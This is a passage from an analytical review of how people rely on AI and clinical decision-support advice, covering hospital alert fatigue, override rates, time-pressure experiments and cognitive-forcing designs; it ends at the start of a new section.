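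Wolczynski and colleagues argue that the lighter burden accounts for the difference, but they estimate that it raised experts' acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, out of a gap of about 15, so something else must explain most of the gap. One possible explanation is that, in the two cases where the AI abstained for one group, it advised the other group to choose a particular option that was no better than another good one. Some people who had already chosen well therefore had to consider a pointless change. The researchers found no sign that more disagreement with the AI led people to accept less of its advice later, but the study still compared abstaining with giving some advice of little use.

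All of the advice in the experiment was right, so accepting more of it could only help or make no difference. The experiment therefore cannot show whether self-rated experts made more receptive by the AI's silence would also accept more wrong advice. The AI also abstained at random, although the instructions said it would advise when its input was likely to be useful. A real system would abstain mainly on the cases that were hardest for it, and people who doubt their own expertise may most want help with those cases.

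## Warnings that come too often: alert fatigue in hospitals

Self-rated experts in the personal finance experiment seem to have tired of constant advice. Hospitals have had a similar problem for more than 20 years with software that checks doctors' prescriptions. Alert fatigue means paying less attention to warnings after seeing many, most of little use. Most of this software follows fixed rules rather than a trained model, but it also gives advice that a busy person can accept or reject.

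### How a prescription sets off a warning

Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, describe how drug allergy alerts work at a large hospital in Birmingham, Alabama. When a doctor orders a drug, the software compares it with the allergies on the patient's record. In 2023, only 9.7% of the resulting alerts were for the recorded drug itself. Another 65.8% were for a different drug in the same class, such as codeine for a patient with a recorded reaction to morphine. The remaining 24.5% were for drugs that the database links more loosely, such as the diuretic furosemide for a patient who had reacted to the antibiotic Bactrim.

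According to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, drug interaction alerts appear when someone selects a drug that could interact with one the patient already takes. They describe the interaction and the possible harm, and often recommend monitoring the patient, changing the dose or stopping a drug.

These alerts are interruptive, meaning the doctor has to respond before continuing. In Birmingham, the doctor can accept the alert, or override it and go ahead with the order by choosing a reason from a list. Passive alerts, such as an icon beside the patient's name, don't stop the order.

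### Too many warnings, or too many useless ones

One explanation for alert fatigue is overload, where doctors have too little time to read every warning closely enough to find the one that matters. Another is that doctors learn from experience that the warnings are rarely worth acting on and stop reading them. Overloaded doctors might do better with fewer warnings or fewer patients. Doctors who have learned to ignore warnings would need to see that the warnings had become more reliable, which could take time.

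Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested a version of this contrast in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using three and a half years of records from 112 clinicians at health centres in and around New York. The records contained about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies.

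If overload was the cause, clinicians should have accepted a smaller share of alerts when they had more patients, sicker patients, more alerts per visit or more repeated alerts. If they were getting used to each alert, which Ancker and colleagues call desensitisation, they should have accepted a new alert less often over time.

Clinicians with more patients or visits did not have lower acceptance rates. But the acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats, which were alerts the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. For a typical clinician, repeats made up 26% of reminders and 32% of drug alerts. (The abstract swaps these two figures.) Clinicians with more repeats than the median accepted 17.0% of their reminders, while the others accepted 25.4%.

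There was little sign of desensitisation. Only one of six new reminders had an early peak followed by a fall. It was for flu vaccinations in people over 65, many of whom had probably had the vaccine elsewhere by later in the season. Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation, and Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

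The results are consistent with overload, but other explanations are possible. If a clinician has time to act on only one reminder per visit, going from three reminders to four lowers the acceptance rate from a third to a quarter, a 25% fall, even if the clinician reads every reminder carefully. Repeated reminders could be a result of overriding as well as a cause, because a reminder often stops once the clinician orders the vaccine but appears again if the clinician overrides it.

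Ancker and colleagues treat uninformative alerts as a source of overload because each one takes effort to dismiss. But clinicians may equally have learned that repeated alerts are not worth reading. The researchers mention a related idea, probability matching, in which people respond to a signal about as often as it proves useful. So their study is better evidence against desensitisation than it is evidence that overload, rather than learned disregard, explains why clinicians ignore alerts.

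Clinicians usually responded to a repeated alert as they had to the original. If they had overridden a drug alert once, they overrode later copies 99.9% of the time. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* similarly reports that the odds of accepting an interaction alert were 97% lower if the patient had received the drug before. In many of these cases the original reason for overriding must still have applied.

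More worryingly, useless alerts may make people miss useful ones. Ancker and colleagues cite a review of patient charts in which the only predictor of inappropriate overrides of interaction alerts was the number of non-critical alerts that appeared at the same time.

### Why overriding nine alerts in ten can be right

In an invented example, doctors write 1,000 orders, of which 10 are harmful. The software flags 90% of harmful orders (its sensitivity) and lets 90% of harmless ones through without an alert (its specificity):

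true alerts = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alerts = 990 × 0.10 = 99

Only 8% of the 108 alerts doctors see are true. There are 99 harmless orders for every harmful one, so even a modest error rate on harmless orders produces far more false alerts than true ones.

If the specificity were 99%, there would be about 10 false alerts and 9 true ones. Raising the sensitivity to 100% instead would add one true alert and leave all 99 false ones.

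The 8% is close to the finding in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, where pharmacists judged 105 of 1,799 alerts (5.8%) to be both correct in content and relevant to the patient.

The table shows four ways in which doctors could respond to the 108 alerts.

| Response | Alerts overridden | Harmful orders stopped (of 10) | Harmless orders stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every alert correctly | 99 (92%) | 9 | 0 |
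| Accepts all true alerts and two false ones | 97 (90%) | 9 | 2 |
| Accepts 11 false alerts and no true ones | 97 (90%) | 0 | 11 |
| Overrides everything unread | 108 (100%) | 0 | 0 |

The two doctors with a 90% override rate are very different, and the doctor who reads nothing has an override rate only eight percentage points higher than the one who makes no mistakes. An override rate depends heavily on how accurate the alerts are. To measure fatigue, researchers need to know how doctors respond to true alerts, and whether that response gets worse as they see more false ones.

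A doctor can be right to override an alert even when it is correct. Van der Sijs's 2009 thesis, *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, distinguishes alerts that are correct for the patient from alerts that are useful to the doctor. For example, a doctor may know that two drugs interact, decide that the patient needs both, and arrange blood tests to watch for problems.

### Where "49 to 96%" comes from

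Ancker and colleagues, like many others, report that doctors override 49 to 96% of alerts. The range comes from a 2006 review by van der Sijs and three colleagues, reprinted in the thesis. They found 17 papers, nine of which gave override rates.

Each end of the range comes from one type of alert in one study. The 96% override rate was for medium-severity drug interactions in primary care in Boston. The 49% rate was for exact allergy matches at a Boston teaching hospital, where it rose to 73% over five years. The review excludes serious overdose alerts from the range because doctors overrode only 27% of them. It also discounts lower rates from a Canadian study, such as 35% for drug interactions, because that study counted some interactions in a separate category. The range is therefore a fair summary of early systems but a poor estimate for any particular hospital.

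The review also contains evidence that many overrides were justified. In one study, reviewers agreed with 95.6% of doctors' overrides of valid alerts. In three studies, patients had adverse events after 2.3% to 6% of overrides. Two of those studies also measured preventable adverse events, which followed 0.8% of overrides in one and none in the other.

### Recent hospital figures

Override rates have not come down since. Masud and colleagues counted 101,492 allergy alerts in Birmingham in 2023. Doctors overrode 98.9% of them, including 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found 4.4 million alerts in two Saudi hospitals and an override rate of 95%. The software produced more than three alerts for every drug that doctors ordered for inpatients.

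*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers only very severe interactions at one large teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021. Doctors overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts. Pharmacists reviewed some of these overrides and made a recommendation in only 3.2% of them. One combination of blood thinners triggered about half of the alerts.

A lower override rate isn't always better, because each override is more likely to be a mistake when most alerts matter. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, an older study, illustrates this in primary care clinics that had removed many unimportant interaction alerts. Doctors accepted 40% of the remaining alerts, but reviewers judged 158 of the 496 overrides they checked (32%) inappropriate. The inappropriate overrides exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or serotonin syndrome, a dangerous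 drug reaction. The reviewers checked only overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode most, so the share among all prescribers is probably lower.

A trade-press article, Fierce Healthcare's *Study: Half of CDS prescription alert overrides are inappropriate*, describes a case of alert fatigue involving a two-year-old boy with a recorded allergy to sulfonamide antibiotics. Staff overrode more than 100 allergy alerts to give him other medicines, then overlooked a new one, and he continued to receive a drug he should not have had. His condition worsened and he later died.

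### What doctors report

Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. The doctors described several experiences as alert fatigue. Some no longer noticed certain alerts, which one doctor compared to furniture. Others recognised an alert by its title or colour and dismissed it unread, which one compared to playing "whack-a-mole". Others found it tiring to work out what an alert meant and how to respond.

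Many of the doctors who dismissed alerts on sight did not feel fatigued, because they thought they could recognise the useless ones quickly and accurately. Some also valued alerts they overrode at once, because the alerts made them think for a moment. Hospital records would count all of these alerts as overridden.

Some doctors read alerts more carefully after making a mistake, but their old habit came back. Newton and colleagues recommend asking clinicians about fatigue as well as measuring their behaviour. This would help, but doctors cannot report missing alerts they no longer notice.

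*Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of doctors and dentists at a Japanese university hospital. Of the 150 respondents who wrote prescriptions, 76% found the alerts useful, 81% thought there were too many, and 55% said they sometimes dismissed alerts without examining them. But 39% said an alert had helped them prevent a serious error. Only a quarter of those invited replied, and they may have been mostly people with strong opinions.

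### Ignoring advice instead of following it

In the skin and chatbot experiments, extra text made people accept more wrong advice. With alerts, too much information has the opposite effect and makes people reject correct advice, which is underreliance. The difference probably depends largely on which response is easier. Someone who sees an AI's diagnosis with a fluent paragraph can finish the task by agreeing, while a doctor who sees an alert has already chosen a drug and can finish by dismissing the alert. In both cases, people stop judging the particular message and do whatever takes less effort.

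The doctor is also in a similar position to participants in an answer-first experiment, who tend to stick to the answer they have already given. In signal detection terms, persuasive explanations lower people's threshold for accepting advice, while repeated false alerts raise it.

Reducing one problem could therefore make the other worse. More persuasive alerts might get a tired doctor to act on a true warning, but they would also make false warnings harder to dismiss.

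### Ranking alerts by severity

One remedy is to sort alerts into levels and interrupt doctors only for the serious ones. At one specialist hospital, *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* measured how many problem prescriptions the system intercepted at each level.

| Level | Alerts | Intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
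| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 0.99% |

Reminders made up 42% of the alerts and about 1% of the interceptions, so the hospital could presumably stop most of them from interrupting anyone and lose few interceptions. But the study cannot isolate the effect of the levels. The most serious problems were probably at the top level, and doctors might have heeded those alerts under any label. The word "mandatory" also suggests that it was difficult to proceed without changing the prescription.

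*Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* describes how Paterno and others compared two hospitals that used the same kind of interaction checks. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts where the software ranked alerts by severity, and 34% where it did not. Perfect acceptance looks more like the result of software blocking the order than of careful reading. Blocking an order is dangerous when the alert is wrong. The 2006 review describes a system in which doctors could never override a penicillin allergy alert, although allergy records are often incomplete or only partly correct.

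Labelling alerts by seriousness may have less effect if the system doesn't also block orders. When van der Sijs added the level of seriousness to drug interaction alerts, doctors were better informed but overrode more of them. This might have been an improvement if the extra overrides were of minor alerts, but we can't tell whether they were from the override rate alone.

### Retiring and repairing alerts

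A few alerts can cause a large share of overrides. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital system, excluding those for drug interactions and allergies. Eleven of the alerts examined accounted for nearly half of all overrides over six months.

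The most frequent alert prompted staff to verify the medicines a patient had been taking at home. It appeared about 303,000 times, and staff overrode it 99% of the time. An expert panel traced the problem to timing, because the alert appeared when doctors opened the medicine list before the pharmacist had finished with it. Changing its timing could fix the problem, while deleting the alert would remove a useful safety check.

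Another alert warned staff that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. Its overrides rose sharply in April 2023, around the time the hospitals stopped requiring everyone to wear masks, although nobody had changed the alert's rule. Four of the eight alerts that produced the most overrides month after month existed to meet regulations, so the hospitals could not simply drop them.

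There is less evidence on what happens after hospitals remove alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after a hospital removed irrelevant interaction alerts. Takizawa and colleagues removed two alerts that together had appeared about 13,000 times a month. One notified doctors that they had prescribed a "powerful drug". The other notified them that the hospital would be paid less for a prescription of seven or more drugs, under a government measure against overprescribing.

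The share of prescriptions for powerful drugs began to fall slightly. The share with seven or more drugs rose by about half a percentage point, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.0096), although the abstract reports no significant effect on prescribing. The second alert, which doctors ranked among the most annoying, may therefore have been useful. Takizawa and colleagues saw no harm to patients, but they did not measure whether doctors paid more attention to the remaining alerts.

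Van der Sijs asked doctors and pharmacists whether their hospital could safely turn off 24 interaction alerts that doctors often overrode, and found few opportunities to do so. An alert that is useless to most doctors may still matter to one who has never come across the interaction.

### Sending alerts to the right person

Tailoring alerts to a person's role avoids some of this difficulty. For example, a hospital could stop warning kidney specialists that ciclosporin, which suppresses the immune system, can harm the kidneys when combined with certain other drugs. But specialists who know about an interaction can still forget it. The 2006 review cites a British study in which 57% of prescribing errors happened when clinicians had a sound plan but made a mistake in carrying it out because they were busy or interrupted.

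In the New York clinics, nurse practitioners (nurses qualified to prescribe) were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept drug alerts, but both groups rarely did: nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% and physicians 0.2%. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may follow guidelines more closely or have less training in pharmacology, in which case the alerts could be more useful to them.

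Hospitals can also send alerts to pharmacists, who pass on only the important ones. In *Development and implementation of "Check of Medication Appropriateness" (CMA)*, doctors accepted 56% of the suggestions pharmacists left as electronic notes and 83% of those they followed up with a phone call. Pharmacists may have phoned about the more urgent problems, so the calls may not explain the whole gap.

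This takes up pharmacists' time, but they also find problems the software misses. In the study where pharmacists judged 5.8% of alerts relevant, alerts prompted only 86 of the pharmacists' 244 interventions for 150 patients.

### Asking for a reason

Some systems require doctors to give a reason for each override in the hope that they will reconsider, but many give no reason or an unhelpful one. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug–drug interaction alerts* (2011), a summary on a US government patient-safety website, 53% of prescribers offered no clinical justification. In the two Saudi hospitals, 37.7% of overrides had no recorded reason.

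In Birmingham, the most common reason given for overriding an alert was "Interaction noted, will take precautions" (42.8%). Doctors there told Masud and colleagues informally that they often expect an alert to be false and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default. In those cases, requiring a reason adds a click but doesn't make the doctor consider the alert.

The reasons doctors give can still help a hospital fix its alerts. In 469 cases, doctors in Birmingham reported that the allergy information was wrong. Each report identifies a record that someone could correct to prevent further false alerts for that patient.

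### Hiding alerts automatically

A trained model could learn from past overrides which alerts doctors are likely to dismiss, and hide those. But it would learn what doctors do, which may differ from what is safe. In Birmingham, a model could be right almost 99% of the time by predicting that doctors would override every allergy alert, including those for life-threatening reactions. Training the model on expert reviews of whether each alert mattered would be safer but more expensive. Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma (2026), in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, note that single-site studies dominate research on AI in clinical decision support, and call for multi-site trials that measure harm to patients.

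A simple rule could also reduce alerts by hiding those for drugs the patient has already received. Masud and colleagues found that in 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug, and in 52% had received it after the allergy was recorded. They suggest that a hospital could potentially hide between 52% and 70% of alerts safely, assuming these patients tolerate the drug. But a record that a patient received a drug does not show whether the patient reacted to it.

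In Masud and colleagues' data, doctors accepted only 1,074 alerts in the whole year, and 718 of those were for drugs that the patient had received before. Hiding all such alerts would have removed two thirds of the warnings that doctors acted on. The override rate wouldn't have improved much either, since doctors overrode 98.8% of the remaining alerts. Masud and colleagues acknowledge that their doctors may override most interruptive alerts out of habit, which makes it hard to tell how many alerts a hospital could hide without putting patients at risk.

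The example with 1,000 orders shows when hiding alerts would be worth the risk. Suppose a filter hides about 90% of the 99 false alerts, but also one of the nine true ones. Doctors now see about 18 alerts, eight of them true. They will stop more harmful orders than before only if

new response to true alerts > old response × 9 ÷ 8

If doctors used to act on a third of the true alerts, they would need to act on more than 37.5% of those that remain to do better than before, which seems achievable with so few false alarms. If they already acted on eight of the nine true alerts, they would have to act on all the remaining ones to do as well as before. So the filter makes most sense where doctors ignore nearly every alert. A hospital that counts only overrides cannot tell whether it is in that position.

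## Explanations under time pressure

A pilot whose wings are icing up, or an emergency doctor with an unstable patient, may have only seconds to act on advice, whereas a doctor who dismisses a prescription alert in a second could usually have taken longer. Many experiments on explanations let people take as long as they like, so their results may not apply when time is this short.

### Two opposite predictions

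A deadline could make people rely on an AI's advice. Solving a problem or checking an explanation takes time, while accepting the advice takes almost none, so accepting it may be all people can do when time is short. An explanation might still reassure them, even though they have no time to test it.

A deadline could also leave people no time to absorb the AI's advice. Someone who has already formed an opinion needs time to notice that the AI disagrees, work out why and change their mind. Without it, they will probably keep their own answer. A short explanation could help them accept correct advice, while a long one would use up the time they need to reconsider.

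The effect of time pressure may depend on whether people see an AI's advice before or after they answer. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) draws on psychological research on anchoring and treats an AI's recommendation as an anchor. In anchoring, people start from the first information they meet and adjust away from it with effort. Under time pressure, they stop adjusting sooner. If a person's own answer is also an anchor, a deadline should make people more likely to follow advice they see first and less likely to follow advice they see after answering.

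### Prescribing medicine to aliens

Swaroop and colleagues asked people to act as doctors and prescribe one medicine to each sick alien in a series. The screen listed the alien's symptoms and a set of rules. One alien had brain fog, a migraine, thirst, bloating and vomiting. One rule said that brain fog leads to low blood pressure, and another said that low blood pressure with migraine, thirst and bloating calls for tranquillisers. Vitamins would also have worked, but they addressed fewer symptoms, so prescribing them earned half a point instead of a full one.

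The AI recommended a medicine and gave one intermediate symptom, such as low blood pressure, as its reason. People could check this reason against the rules fairly easily, but doing so did not show whether another medicine was better. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an adequate one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Agreeing with either of the last two counted as overreliance, so the overreliance figures include people who accepted a medicine that worked.

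Time pressure came from a 60-second countdown for each alien, which turned orange, then red, and then ran below zero. The countdown strongly encouraged participants to answer in time but did not require them to.

In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, with or without timers. One group saw the AI's advice together with each puzzle. A second group answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer, with 20 more seconds on the timer. A third got a random mix of these two displays and puzzles without advice, and a fourth had no AI.

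| | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer | Seconds per puzzle, timer | Overreliance, no timer | Overreliance, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | | |
| Advice with the puzzle | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Advice after own answer | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Random mix | 73% | 73% | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

The timer made everyone faster, but it increased overreliance most among people who saw the advice with the puzzle, by 18 percentage points (p = 0.008), compared with eight points for people who answered before seeing it. This fits the prediction that people in a hurry rely on advice already in front of them.

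Their scores hardly fell, however. Under the timer, people without AI lost 15 points, while people who saw the advice with the puzzle lost three. The advice raised scores by about 11 points without a timer and 23 with one, although each group without AI had only about 20 people. Overreliance did little harm because the AI recommended the best medicine on 60% of puzzles, and half of its other recommendations still earned half a point.

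At these speeds, someone who saw the advice with the puzzle would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and earn about 22 points, while someone who answered first would treat about 22 and earn about 17. Swaroop and colleagues reasonably conclude that showing the advice from the start gives a better balance of speed and accuracy under time pressure. That conclusion would change if wrong treatments did far more harm than slow ones.

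The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the explanation, because the AI always gave its recommendation and reason together. People might have accepted the recommendations just as often without a reason.

In the researchers' earlier experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. Overreliance on advice shown with the puzzle rose only from 51% to 56%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.13). People who had worked under the timer kept working quickly without it. If the same happens at work, staff may rush through advice on quiet days because they learned to do so on busy ones.

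### People who overrely and people who don't

Swaroop and colleagues also divided people into two equal groups by how often they overrelied. People's behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted which group they would be in during the last ten, with or without a timer. The half that overrelied less scored higher than both the AI alone and people without AI. The other half mostly did no better than the AI alone.

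Part of this result follows from the definition, since people who agree with bad recommendations will score lower. But the pattern largely held when people were sorted on the first half of the session and scored on the second. Overreliance therefore seems to be a fairly steady habit, at least over 20 minutes. Personality questionnaires did not predict it significantly.

According to the paper, people who overrelied were also faster, but the strength of the link is unclear. The paper gives a correlation of −0.04 under time pressure, with p = 0.0008, but a correlation that small could not be statistically significant with 138 people. The −0.04 is probably the slope of a regression line.

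The best time to show AI advice may depend on whether a person tends to overrely on it. Among people with timers in the mixed group, those who overrelied scored 55% on hard puzzles when the advice came with the puzzle and 70% when it came after their own answer. The others scored about the same either way on hard puzzles and were faster when the advice came with the puzzle. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that a system could slow down only the people who overrely, and only on hard problems.

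This was an exploratory analysis of perhaps two dozen people who overrelied. A real system would also have to identify such people, which requires cases where the right answer later becomes known. Showing advice only some of the time can also affect overreliance. Without a timer, people in the mixed group overrelied more on advice shown with the puzzle than people who always saw it with the puzzle, but this difference disappeared under time pressure.

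### Cutting the time to look or the time to reconsider

When people answer before seeing an AI's advice, a deadline can shorten either their time to study the problem or their time to weigh the advice. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) varied these times separately, using a spatial reasoning task and a task that involved estimating the number of items.

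The effect of shortening the study time depended on the task. Allowing more time to reconsider had a more consistent effect, making people more likely to follow the AI's suggestion. People generally stuck to their first answers. These results support the prediction that a deadline leaves people no time to take in advice that arrives after they have answered.

In the alien experiment, by contrast, people who answered first overrelied slightly more under the timer. Swaroop and colleagues put time pressure on both phases and did not vary it separately for each. People may be less attached to a rushed first answer and so more willing to give it up.

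Some eye-tracking evidence suggests that accepting advice takes attention. In *Understanding User Reliance on AI in Assisted Decision-Making*, Cao and Huang found that people who spent a larger share of their time looking at the AI's suggestion agreed with it more often. This is only a correlation, and people may look longer at a suggestion they already like.

Relying less on AI advice helps only when the advice is wrong. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje tested people who judged whether two photographs showed the same face. Delaying the AI's advice and showing it selectively reduced overreliance, but people also disregarded correct advice more often. A tight time limit for reconsidering would probably make them do so even more.

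### A time limit, a fine and two kinds of explanation

Haduong and Smith tested pressure and explanations together. Their 302 participants judged 24 hotel reviews, answering before and after seeing the AI's advice. On eight reviews, people earned 50 cents for each right answer. On another eight, they also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer. On the rest, they earned the 50 cents only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

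A third of the participants saw no explanation, and another third saw highlights on the words that had influenced the classifier. The rest saw up to about 50 words from ChatGPT justifying whichever label the classifier gave.

The table compares each group's results with its own results under the plain bonus. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) means adopting correct advice, and relative self-reliance (RSR) means keeping a correct answer.

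| Explanation | Fine: adopting right advice | Fine: keeping right answers | Time limit: adopting right advice | Time limit: keeping right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Little change | About 6% lower | Little change | Lower |
| Highlighted words | Higher | Unchanged | Lower | Lower |
| Text | About 5% lower | About 8% lower | Lower | Lower |

Text explanations improved both measures under the plain bonus, but the time limit significantly reduced both. The fine also significantly reduced how often people who saw text explanations kept their correct answers. Results with highlights improved under the fine and worsened under the time limit, though these changes were less certain.

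Under the time limit, people who saw explanations adopted less of the AI's correct advice and gave up more of their own correct answers. Haduong and Smith attribute the results to people relying more on the AI, and a few participants said they had simply gone along with it. But greater reliance alone would have led people to adopt more correct advice as well as more wrong advice. The people who saw explanations seem instead to have become worse at choosing when to switch, which neither of the two predictions covers.

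Reading time may explain part of this. Adults read about four words a second, so a 50-word explanation takes about 12 seconds to read. The reviews were 45 to 120 words long, and reading the longest would take the full 30 seconds allowed. But people under the time limit spent only 20 seconds per review on average, compared with about 30 in the other conditions, so they hurried more than they had to.

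The measures are noisy, because each person contributed only about two cases to each measure in each condition.

### Does more detail make up for less time?

Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, tested whether a more transparent display could reduce the effects of a short time limit. Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to choose between uninhabited vehicles for missions with the help of automated advice. With less time, they used the advice less accurately and reported more workload. With the more transparent display, they used the advice more accurately and rated trust and usability higher, but these benefits did not offset the harm from the shorter limit.

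Extra detail can help people in a hurry even if it doesn't reduce the effect of time pressure. In an invented example, people with 25 seconds to decide make the right choice 80% of the time with a sparse display and 85% with a full one. With 12 seconds, the figures are 74% and 79%. Hurrying lowers accuracy by six points with either display, but the full display is five points better at either speed, so a designer choosing between the two would choose it.

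Detail can even save time if it spares the user some work. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found that people doing a similar vehicle task decided faster and reported less workload with a high level of additional information than with a medium one. The information improved decisions only when the system also recommended a vehicle. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* likewise reports that in most studies greater transparency reduces decision time or leaves it unchanged.

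These displays suit a short deadline unusually well. Bar charts show travel time and fuel use, so people don't have to do the sums themselves, and participants practise with the same layout until they know where to look. A paragraph about an unfamiliar patient doesn't spare the reader any arithmetic, and the reader hasn't practised finding information in it.

### Decisions in four seconds

Some researchers have tested much shorter limits, mostly with advice that came without explanations. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes a luggage-screening experiment by Rieger and Manzey in which people had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray. People performed worse with the shorter limit whether or not they had a decision aid, and they agreed with many of the aid's wrong recommendations.

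Salatino and colleagues asked 36 military cadets and officers to decide in either 4 or 15 seconds whether to launch simulated drone attacks, with or without AI advice. The researchers expected people to rely more on the AI when they had less time. They reported no effect of the time limit or the advice on how often people attacked.

People did feel less responsible with AI and under time pressure. On a scale from −100 to 100, their ratings averaged 69 with AI and 75 without, and 71 with four seconds to decide compared with 73 with 15. Salatino and colleagues take the lower ratings under the four-second limit as support for the idea that time pressure leads to overreliance. But the comparison includes decisions made without AI, so people may have felt less responsible just because they were rushed. The difference between the time limits is also very small, at two or three points on a 200-point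 scale.

There is less evidence from real emergencies. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI support for time-critical medical events, says research on how people work with AI in this setting is limited. Swaroop and colleagues mention emergency rooms as a reason for their work, but acknowledge that they don't know whether experts under time pressure would behave like their online participants.

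### A deadline is not the same as workload or high stakes

An emergency doctor often faces a deadline, a heavy workload and high stakes at once, but the three affect the choice to check advice differently. Checking is worthwhile if it raises the chance of being right (from a to c) by enough, given the value of a right answer (V), to justify the effort. A deadline adds a further condition:

time needed to check < time left

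High stakes raise V. In the hotel experiment, people facing a fine spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer on the advice. Their accuracy barely changed, probably because the task was so hard that thinking longer did not help. If so, c was hardly higher than a, and a larger V made little difference.

Checking advice takes more effort under a heavy workload, because every second spent on it is taken from other tasks. This can happen without a deadline. The convoy operators, for example, had several tasks at once, but the simulation paused while they decided on a route.

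Lehman (2019), in *The Effects of Automation Transparency and Reliability on Task Shedding*, found that explanations affected neither people's trust in automation nor their willingness to hand a task over to it in a simulated military surveillance setting. Lehman suggests that the demands of the main task may have kept people from using anything beyond the automation's recommendation. People also kept doing the task themselves rather than hand it over, even when this meant running out of time.

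A deadline can leave no time to check an AI's answer, however much the answer matters. It can also make people miss more errors when they do check. Telling an emergency doctor that a decision is important doesn't give the doctor more time to check, but a lighter workload might.

Experiments often make these differences hard to see. In the vehicle study, participants with the shorter time limit reported more workload, but workload questionnaires such as the NASA-TLX include a question about time pressure. A higher score could mean that the task became more demanding, or only that participants noticed the shorter limit.

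### What people can use in a few seconds

An explanation is usable under a deadline if a person can read it and check it against the case before time runs out. At four words a second, a person with a four-second limit can read about 16 words, with no time left to look at the case. The step-by-step reasoning that helped the radiologists averaged 189 words, which would take about 47 seconds to read at that speed.

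A visual explanation drawn directly on the problem, such as a path through a maze, is the most likely to help under time pressure. Charts in a fixed layout also seem to work with a 12-second limit if people have practised using them.

A very short reason can work when it names one thing to check that the person can see immediately, as with the intermediate symptom in the alien puzzles. Highlighted words are quick to see, but highlighting an unremarkable word such as "is" gives a hurried reader nothing to check.

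Explanations written as paragraphs are the least suited to time pressure, especially when the reader has nothing to compare them with. A rationale for a matter of opinion, like those shown to evaluators screening applications for MIT Solve, is hard to check even without a time limit. In the hotel experiment, the time limit significantly reduced the benefits of written reasons on both measures.

Some information is more useful before the time pressure begins. The heartbeat display, for example, probably helped drivers by making them watch the road before they had to take over. A hospital could teach staff in advance which kinds of case a system gets wrong, so that in an emergency they only have to recognise the kind of case.

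These conclusions combine experiments that differed in task, time limit and type of explanation. A single experiment would give a firmer answer if it showed people the same advice with a chart, a short reason, a paragraph or no explanation, under limits of, say, 5, 15 and 60 seconds, and counted how much wrong advice they caught. The alien experiments had no group that saw the advice alone.

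## Making people think before they accept

People also accept wrong advice when they have plenty of time to check it. A better explanation does little for someone who doesn't examine it, so some designers make people think before they can see or accept the advice. Researchers call this cognitive forcing.

### From diagnostic checks to AI advice

The idea comes from efforts to reduce misdiagnosis. Research on diagnostic errors suggests that doctors often know enough to reach the right diagnosis but are misled by a bias or put the information together badly. One remedy is to teach doctors about these biases in advance. Another is to interrupt them while they are deciding, with a checklist, a pause (a "diagnostic time-out"), or a request to rule out an alternative. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports that studies have found such interruptions improve diagnostic accuracy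 more than the teaching does.

Buçinca and colleagues adapted the interruptions to AI advice in three designs:

- **On demand.** The screen hides the advice and its explanation until the person clicks a button. Someone who has asked for an explanation may be more willing to read it, and some evidence suggests that people resist unrequested advice that contradicts their first idea.
- **Own answer first.** The person goes through the same steps as in an answer-first experiment. If the AI disagrees with their first answer, they may want to know why.
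- **Wait.** The screen shows "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds before the advice appears. The person may form an idea of the answer during the wait and then check whether the explanation supports it.

Only the design that asks people for their own answer first requires them to think. In the others, they can click the button at once or wait out the 30 seconds without considering the question.

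### An experiment with photographed meals

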